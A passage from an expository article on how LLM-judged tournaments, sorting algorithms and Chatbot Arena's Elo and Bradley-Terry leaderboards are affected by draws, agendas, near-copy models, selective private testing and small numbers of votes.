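They call this variation small relative to the differences between methods. That is hard to accept for Gemini on HMMT, where the best and worst draws differ by 4.3 points (four problems out of 93), the same as the main run's lead over the other methods. The lead doesn't depend on a lucky draw, though, because even the worst draw solved three more problems than the best other method. With GPT-5.2 on the same test, the worst draw only matched the best other method, and the lead averaged 1.5 points across the five draws, compared with 3.2 in the main run.

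These totals may hide larger effects on individual problems, since changing the draw can gain one problem and lose another. Some of the variation may also come from random tie-breaking.

Guan and Du think the draw matters little because most problems have several correct answers among the eight. When a correct answer met an incorrect one, the judges chose the correct one 78% to 92% of the time, depending on the test and the model. Suppose they do so 88% of the time and two of the eight answers are correct. If the two meet in the first round, one advances and must then win twice more, so a correct answer wins the tournament 77% of the time. If they start in opposite halves of the bracket, the chance is 91%. If only one answer is correct, it needs three wins wherever it starts, and its chance is 68%.

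The judges' preferences were transitive in 89% to 98% of groups of three answers, depending on the judge, compared with the 75% expected from coin tosses. These figures are for individual judges, but a vote among five judges decides each match, so they don't measure how often the match results cycle.

The chess validity test gives the clearest measure of how much accuracy a knockout loses. Each problem requires a legal square to complete the last move of a game. GPT-5.2 got 57.3% of the 300 problems right with a single answer. At least one of its eight answers was correct on 80%, so a perfect selector would have scored 80%. The knockout scored 70%. Guan and Du also tried a round robin, in which the judges compared all 28 pairs and the answer with the most wins was chosen, and it scored 75.7%. Of the 240 problems with a correct answer available, the knockout chose a wrong answer on 30 and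 the round robin on 13. Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of the available signal, but it achieved only 56% of the possible improvement over a single answer, compared with 81% for the round robin.

On some tests, better selection could hardly help. All 16 of GPT-5.2's answers were wrong on 57% of the HMMT problems, and the knockout picked a wrong answer when a correct one was available on only 1% of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, this happened with Gemini's answers on 14% of questions.

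### Sorting with an LLM as the comparator

Some applications need a ranking and not just a winner. For example, a search system may retrieve 100 documents and ask an LLM to put the most relevant ones first. Comparing every pair would take 4,950 comparisons. Sorting algorithms, such as the insertion sort that a chair can use to influence a committee's ranking, need far fewer because they assume transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, they place A above C without comparing the two. But a wrong comparison can then also misplace documents in pairs that the LLM never compared.

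Heap sort arranges the items in a tree in which each item beats the two directly below it, so the best item is at the top. The algorithm removes that item, moves one from the bottom into its place, lets it sink until the tree is in order again, and repeats. Suppose the true order of seven documents, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, E, F, G. The tree starts with E at the top and C and B below it. A and F are below C, and D and G are below B. The judge's only mistake is to prefer F to A.

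Only the better of A and F is compared with C. The judge wrongly picks F, which loses to C, so A stays at the bottom of the tree without ever being compared with C. B reaches the top and is ranked first. If the judge repeats its mistake whenever A and F are compared, A can't rise until F has left the tree, and the final order is B, C, D, E, F, A, G, with the best document, A, in sixth place. If the judge makes the mistake only once, A finishes third.

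In a round robin, the same mistake takes away only one of A's six wins. A and B then have five wins each, and A still comes first if their direct comparison breaks the tie. In *Sift or Get Off the PoC*, Gross (2025) makes the same criticism of heap sort, that one wrong judgement can permanently keep a relevant document out of the top results. Gross's method instead ranks small random batches many times and averages each document's position.

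How much such errors matter depends on the algorithm and the starting order. In *LLM-RankFusion*, Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2024) used LLMs to sort the top 100 search results for each of 43 queries. They started the sort from either the search engine's order or a deliberately difficult one, the reverse of the ranking the same LLM produced by comparing every pair. The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how well each method placed relevant documents in the top ten.

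| Judge | Bubble sort, search order | Bubble sort, difficult order | Heap sort, search order | Heap sort, difficult order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.0 | 39.6 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.4 | 36.0 | 73.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.7 | 12.5 | 67.7 | 61.5 |

Bubble sort compares neighbouring documents and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. A document at the bottom must pass 90 others to reach the top ten, and a single loss or tie can block it. In heap sort, it has to climb at most six levels. But the difficult order was designed to make bubble sort fail, and other orders may be difficult for heap sort. Across 100 different starting orders, two bubble-sort rankings by GPT-4 disagreed on an average of 33% of pairs, compared with 16% for two heap-sort rankings.

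For an average query, GPT-4's judgements were inconsistent in about 4,500 of the 161,700 groups of three documents, but only 79 of the inconsistent groups were cycles. The rest involved ties, which Zeng and colleagues recorded whenever the judge's choice changed with the order of the two documents in the prompt. Correcting this position bias raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score from 51.8 to 70.6 with bubble sort and from 64.7 to 71.2 with heap sort.

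Zeng and colleagues then merged the two algorithms' rankings with a Borda count, which added little. For GPT-4, the merged ranking scored 75.0, compared with 74.8 for heap sort alone, and it varied slightly more with the starting order. It also required about 4,550 comparisons instead of 970.

Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues (2025), in *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?*, found that heap sort, bubble sort and quicksort produced rankings of similar quality. All three algorithms started from the search engine's order, so the result doesn't show that their rankings would be equally good from a bad starting order. The main difference was speed. Quicksort compares every other document with one pivot document, so a computer can process many comparisons at once. With two comparisons per batch, quicksort needed about 44% fewer batches than heap sort, in which each result determines the next pair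 to compare.

Quicksort also limits the damage from a wrong comparison, at least when errors are rare. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, calculate that with random pivots it produces up to about twice as many wrongly ordered pairs as asking about every pair and keeping each answer. If the judge wrongly compares two documents that are 20 places apart in the true order, one lands on the wrong side of the other and of the 19 in between, so 20 pairs end up in the wrong order. But quicksort compares two documents that far apart only 2 times in 21, so the average is about 1.9 pairs. In return, sorting 100 documents takes about 650 comparisons on average, instead of the 4,950 needed to ask about every pair.

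When the judge sees larger batches, the agenda can also change how it judges each document. In *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2025), a model marked the relevant documents in batches of ten. An estimated 36% of the variation in its judgements of a given document came from the order of the batch and 9% from which other documents were in it. Most of the rest was random. Averaging over random batches, with extra attention to promising documents, improved rankings on difficult queries by 15% to 25% compared with other methods, including a form of heap sort. But the heap sort compared only three documents at a time, so each of its calls covered less material.

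### Scores and rankings from a knockout

A knockout gives little information about most answers, since half leave after one match, and this matters if the aim is to grade every answer. In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025), the judge scores both answers in each match, the higher-scoring one advances, and each answer's final grade is the average of its scores. The average correlation with expert grades was 0.405 when the judge graded answers separately and 0.475 with the knockout when the judge saw each pair in both orders.

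The largest judge, Llama 3.1 70B, improved from 0.615 to 0.648 on university exam answers but fell from 0.397 to 0.268 on translations. Grades agreed better with the experts' for exam answers that lasted longer in the tournament, but less well for translations that lasted longer. Sandan and colleagues suggest that a capable judge can grade answers to a simple task well without comparing them, in which case seeing other answers only adds noise.

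In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used knockouts to rank eight models with nearly equal benchmark scores. An LLM first sorted the models' answers into rough tiers, which determined the bracket. The resulting rankings, averaged over many tasks, had correlations of 0.57 to 0.93 with those from a full round robin, depending on the benchmark. When another LLM wrote more detailed criteria for the later rounds, the correlations rose to between 0.83 and 1.00. For one coding benchmark, the plain knockout cost an estimated $48, the knockout with extra criteria $59 and the round robin $174. The correlations do not measure agreement with human judgement.

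### What the remedies cost

Several formats depend less on the draw than a knockout does. In double elimination, an answer is out only after its second loss. In a Swiss tournament, every answer stays in, and each round pairs answers with similar records.

| Procedure | Matches with 8 answers | Matches with 16 answers | GPT-5.2 on chess validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single elimination | 7 | 15 | 70.0% |
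| Swiss rounds | 12 | 32 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 30–31 | 72.3% |
| Five separate brackets | 35 | 75 | Not tested as a combined method |
| Round robin | 28 | 120 | 75.7% |

Guan and Du use ten calls per match, because five judges each compare the two answers twice. With eight answers, single elimination takes 70 calls and a round robin takes 280.

As in the example with strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, a random draw takes away a chair's power without adding comparisons, but the result still depends on luck. Repeating the whole knockout with new draws reduces that dependence. However, n/2 separate knockouts take as many comparisons as a round robin, so with eight answers, repetition saves comparisons only if the organiser runs no more than three knockouts in total or reuses the results of pairs that have already met.

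Double elimination takes roughly twice as many comparisons as single elimination, but one wrong judgement cannot eliminate an answer. It gained 2.3 points on chess validity but did not help consistently. On the other chess task, which asks for the best move, a chess engine rated the moves chosen from GPT-5.2's answers at 1.91 pawns with double elimination, 1.94 with Swiss rounds and 1.98 with single elimination. For Gemini, the figures were 0.19, 0.17 and 0.17 in the same order. Redrawing the single-elimination bracket alone moved Gemini's figure between 0.13 and 0.21, so these differences do not establish which format is better.

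The evidence for Swiss rounds is stronger when they are used to rank models over many tasks. *PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models acting as counsellors to 100 simulated clients. A Swiss tournament used 600 comparisons per model instead of the round robin's 1,000, and the final ratings did not differ significantly. Averaging over 100 clients evens out individual errors, which is not possible in a single tournament between eight answers.

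A league in which each answer meets only some of the others is another compromise. In the GPQA experiments with 16 answers, accuracy stopped improving once each answer had met four or five opponents, compared with 15 in a round robin. Like a round robin, though, a league is vulnerable to clones, which are common when one model writes all the answers.

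## Votes on public model leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of visitors to its website. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or calls a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

Visitors write the prompts, but the operators set the agenda by deciding which models take part and how often each pair is compared. Adding or removing a model changes the options, so its effect on the full ranking isn't strictly an agenda effect. But someone who only wants to know whether model A is better than model B relies partly on how each did against other models, and for that question, changing the other models changes the agenda.

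Sampling error also affects the rankings, because a different group of visitors would have voted somewhat differently. Collecting more votes on the same schedule would gradually remove sampling error but leave an agenda effect in place.

### Elo ratings and the order of votes

Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, published the first leaderboard in May 2023. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates two players' ratings after every game. If R(A) and R(B) are the current ratings, the predicted chance that A wins is

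E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

If A wins, it gains K × (1 − E) points and B loses the same number. If B wins, A loses K × E points and B gains them. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, give 32 as the conventional value of K.

Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 and win two votes each.

| After vote | A's rating if A wins the first two | A's rating if B wins the first two |
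|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,016 | 984 |
| 2 | 1,031 | 969 |
| 3 | 1,012 | 988 |
| 4 | 995 | 1,005 |

B's rating is always 2,000 minus A's, so whichever model wins the last two votes finishes about 11 points ahead. More votes don't solve the problem. If A wins ten votes and B then wins ten, B finishes 130 points ahead, and the ratings predict that B will win 68% of future votes, although each has won ten. A smaller K would reduce the effect, but a new model would then take longer to reach its proper rating.

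The effect also appeared in Arena's own data. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces a demonstration by the site's operators in which several models' ratings changed substantially when the same votes were processed in reverse order. One partial remedy is to shuffle the votes many times and average the resulting ratings. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) tested this with up to 10,000 shuffles of 1,000 results.

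Arena's operators switched to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023. They explained in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that Elo counts recent games more heavily because it assumes that players' performance changes over time. A language model's weights stay the same unless someone trains it further, so *PARIKSHA* (2024) concludes that the order of its contests shouldn't matter. As with reward models, a Bradley-Terry fit depends on a total over all the votes, which is the same in any order. A and B, with two wins each, therefore get equal scores. *am-ELO* (2025) proposes the same change for other rankings that use Elo.

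### How often each pair meets

A Bradley-Terry fit removes the effect of order, but the choice of pairs can still matter. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that Arena's developers published in 2024. The method more often draws pairs whose votes should most reduce uncertainty in the scores. When fitting the scores, it divides each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair, so a pair drawn ten times as often has no more influence in total. This prevents the kind of distortion that arose with reward models, where comparing A with C half as often as the other pairs put A first.

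*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler calculation based on Arena's own code. It counts each win twice and each tie as one win for each model, with no correction for how often a pair meets. The schedule of pairings can therefore shift the scores wherever the votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model.

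### Votes between near-copies

Bakshi and colleagues measured one such departure in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They expected votes between similar models to be more one-sided than the scores predicted, as in Debreu's example. Before looking at the votes, they sorted the pairs into four groups: versions of the same model, different sizes from one generation, other models from the same lab, and unrelated models. They then added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

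log-odds that i beats j = k × (s(i) − s(j))

The multiplier k is 1 for unrelated pairs. Leaving out ties, the estimates of k were 1.37 for versions (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for sizes (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from one lab (1.01 to 1.19). A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 55% to 57%, or from 70% to 76%.

Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. This comparison doesn't depend on the multiplier formula. Bakshi and colleagues made the same comparison for every pair with enough shared opponents. Unrelated pairs matched the prediction almost exactly, with a slope of 0.99. The slope was 1.28 for different versions of a model, 1.23 for different sizes, and 1.10 for other pairs from the same lab.

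The multipliers stayed above 1 when Bakshi and colleagues changed the analysis, although their size varied.

| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, ties left out | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as a separate outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| English prompts only | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Separate scores for every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
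| Each model's first four weeks left out | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Newer models, April to July 2025 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

The treatment of ties matters because people declare ties more often between related models (44% of votes for versions and 43% for sizes) than between unrelated ones (35%). Counting ties as half wins pulls the results towards even. The weekly scores address another possible explanation, that Arena often compares a new model with its predecessor in the weeks after launch, when the voters and prompts may be different. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, which is also evidence against this explanation.

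The 2025 data are less conclusive because they contain far fewer votes. The three multipliers together differ clearly from 1, but with the main analysis's minimum of 50 votes per pair, the interval for each multiplier reaches or nearly reaches 1. In the 2025 data, similarity of wording predicted how one-sided the votes were, and knowing which models were related added little to the prediction. In the 2024 data, family relationships still improved the prediction after accounting for wording and style. The study therefore shows that the scores understate the odds between related models, but the reason remains unclear.

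Correcting for the effect barely changes the leaderboard. In the main data, scores changed by an average of 2.2 points and at most 8, no model moved more than three places, and no two versions or sizes of a model swapped order. A multiplier stretches the gap between two related models without changing which is ahead, and about 89% of the votes compared unrelated models.

The agenda matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes between the two versions gave a win rate that was typically within 3 percentage points of the true one. Estimating the win rate from votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points. This error is an agenda effect, because more votes on the same pairs would not remove it. Direct votes therefore become more accurate than indirect ones once there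 are roughly 400 of them.

The correction is harder to apply to new models. Bakshi and colleagues set the multipliers from the 2024 votes, then used them to predict the 2025 votes between related models. The improvement in the predictions was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Adding a near-copy to the menu

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't be used to measure how a third answer would change the odds between them. To test for such an effect, Bakshi and colleagues had eight models answer 200 Arena prompts and used four LLM judges to choose from menus of two or three answers. One menu had answers from two related models and an outsider. In another, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the related models. Luce's condition requires the odds between the outsider and the remaining related model to be the same in both menus.

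Across all prompts combined, the related model raised the log-odds in the outsider's favour by 0.10 (interval 0.05 to 0.16), which would turn even odds into about 52.5% to 47.5%. The shift was positive for all four judges. If two of three equally good options were perfect copies, the shift would be 0.69, because the copies would split one share between them.

Comparing the odds on each prompt separately removed most of the shift. The average shift fell to 0.03 (interval −0.03 to 0.09), although two judges still showed a clear shift of 0.12.

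Combining votes from different prompts can make the odds between two models depend on the menu, even if Luce's condition holds on each prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for poems. Models A and B are related, and each has strength 3 on code and 1 on poems. Model C has strength 1 on code and 3 on poems, and model D has strength 2 on both. If the menu is A, C and D, each gets a third of the choices overall. If B replaces D, C gets 37% and A and B get 31% each. The overall log-odds between C and A have shifted by 0.17, although the odds between them haven't changed on any prompt. Bakshi and colleagues found that related models tended to do well on the same prompts.

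In ratings from 1,396 people who had seen two to four answers on one screen, related models' scores moved together, but only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, showed a clear shift in which answer people preferred.

### Private tests and removed models

Similarity affects how to interpret the votes, and Arena's operators also influence which models receive any. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had submitted models to Arena.

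Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the highest score exploits sampling error. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. This bias could occur even with a fair schedule of pairs, so it isn't an agenda effect. The researchers' main proposed remedy is to publish every score and limit the number of private versions.

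"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports large differences in how often models appeared. On some days, the most heavily sampled OpenAI or Google models appeared in up to 34% of contests, about ten times the maximum for models from Allen AI. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Extra votes mainly make a model's score more precise, and shift it systematically only if the votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Developers benefit more directly by training on the data. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test of Arena-style prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%.

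Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without telling their developers, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. A removed model collects no new votes, so its score depends on older prompts and opponents, while newer models face different ones. Arena fits the scores as if all these results were comparable.

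Singh and colleagues had raised their concerns about sampling with Arena's operators in November 2024. The next month, the operators published a policy committing them to a consistent sampling rate. The researchers believe their questions helped prompt the policy, but say they still saw differences afterwards. They recommend that Arena return to its published method of favouring the most uncertain pairs, and that it remove equal shares of proprietary and open models.

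Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, estimated how much removing one model could change the ranking of the others. Using 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, they deleted the model with the most influence on the ranking, along with all its votes. This changed the positions of 28 models, one of them by ten places. The overall order changed more modestly, with the Kendall correlation falling by 0.03, equivalent to about 1.5% of pairs switching order. Some of the change is probably sampling error, since the deletion also removed 6.2% of the votes.

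### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Huang and colleagues found that deleting two of the same 57,477 votes changed the top model, with two versions of GPT-4 Turbo swapping places. The deleted votes were losses by the version that had been second to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

Such upsets have an unusually strong influence on a Bradley-Terry fit, because each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model is predicted to beat an opponent 95% of the time, a win pulls its score up by only 0.05, but a loss pulls it down by 0.95. Against an equal opponent, either result pulls by 0.5.

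| Data | Number of votes or games | Deletions that changed first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| Basketball games (NBA) | 109,892 | 17 |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also includes only six models, and larger gaps between them could explain much of the difference in stability.

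Deleting the two votes reveals little about the effect of the agenda. An average model in the Arena data took part in about 1,800 votes, and in that many even contests, chance would typically change the number of wins by about 21. If two votes can reverse the order of two models, the data don't show which is better. Leaderboards can report this uncertainty. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code the company released for its rankings, calculates a 95% confidence interval for each score, and Arena displays models as tied when their intervals overlap.

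Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the analysis to adding and reversing votes. On the Arena data, their method changed the top model by reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine. The method uses an approximation to find influential votes, so these numbers may not be the smallest possible. Reversing one vote swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but it took 12 reversals to swap them so that their confidence intervals did not overlap. Across all the data sets, this stricter standard required about 13 times as many changes on average.

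Reversing 30 carefully chosen votes lowered the Kendall correlation with the original ranking to about 0.985, equivalent to 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changing order. Thirty random changes had almost no effect, so these results are more relevant to deliberate manipulation than to ordinary variation. In simulated attempts to move a model into or out of the top places, the paper's method needed about 74 votes, compared with 92 for an earlier method.

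### When metrics act as voters

Many leaderboards combine several measurements instead of people's votes. HELM, for example, records the accuracy, speed and answer length of language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treated each metric as a voter that ranks the models, and took the majority's choice for each pair. In formal logic, one of the subjects, the metrics' rankings produced exactly the three-voter cycle.

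| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two metrics to one. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle under any three of six metrics, so cycles are easy to find, but the figure doesn't measure how often a particular leaderboard would contain one.

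A separate test of 83 sets of models gives a better idea of how often majority results form a consistent ranking. With three accuracy metrics, they always did. With two accuracy metrics and one cost metric, they did 99.94% of the time. With one accuracy metric and two cost metrics, the figure fell to 80.84%.

Accuracy metrics usually rank models similarly, so two of them can outvote a third metric on every pair, and their shared ranking becomes the result. A cycle requires three metrics that all rank the models differently. Accuracy, speed and answer length often do, since a larger model may be more accurate but slower, and a fast model may write long answers.

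Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but makes the order depend on which other models are included. On world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 but fell behind both when Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2. Llama 2 was less accurate than the others but faster than Claude, so adding it lowered Claude's rank for speed but not GPT-3.5's. The researchers found similar reversals in 44 subjects.

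They recommend checking whether the majority results form a ranking before publishing one. If they don't, a leaderboard can still show a Condorcet winner, if there is one, or the top cycle as a shortlist. In the HELM data, 84% of cases had a Condorcet winner when the metrics were accuracy, time and length. Changes of up to 10% in running times could alter the full ranking in about a third of the cases that had one, and the winner in about 14%.

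### Alternatives to a single score

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking that places a model each large minority likes near the top. Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A Bradley-Terry ranking puts a, b and c in the top three places, although 40% of users rank those three models last. Haghtalab and colleagues construct another population that has the same pairwise results, but where every user's favourite is a, b or c. Arena can't tell these two populations apart from its pairwise percentages, however many votes it collects.

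The paper's standard, local stability, requires that for each model outside the top k, no more than 1/k of users prefer it to every model in the top k. In the first population, 40% prefer f to a, b and c. That is more than a third, so f should be in the top three. The proposed method collects several comparisons from each user and chooses new pairs based on the answers, to find groups that the ranking doesn't yet represent. In simulations based on 20 Arena models, the Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four or five when users' preferences were tightly clustered, while the new rankings met the standard throughout.

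The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. For a full ranking, it allows roughly 64/k of users to prefer an excluded model, so it guarantees nothing unless the list has more than 64 models. The method also needs new votes, because it has to choose which pairs users compare, and it assumes that each user's ranking stays the same from prompt to prompt. Most importantly, a higher place no longer means that more people prefer the model. In the example, f gets a top-three place although 60% of users like it least.

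Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) propose a set of winners for each kind of prompt, task or user in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*. Their method, NashEval, estimates how often each model beats each of the others in that setting, then calculates a version of the maximal lottery, which assigns each model a probability. The winners are the models with a probability above zero, so there can be several when models beat each other in a cycle.

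The method adds a smoothing term so that small errors in the estimated win rates don't cause large changes in the lottery. As a result, a Condorcet winner with a narrow lead may share the lottery's probability with other models. With a common form of smoothing set at 0.1, a model that beats its only rival 52% of the time gets a probability of 70%, and the rival gets 30%. NashEval also has to estimate results for pairs that nobody compared in a given setting. This requires that every relevant comparison had some chance of being shown, and that the choice of comparisons didn't depend on unrecorded factors that also affect the votes. Users get a shortlist for their purpose, but no overall ranking and no order among the models left off the shortlist.
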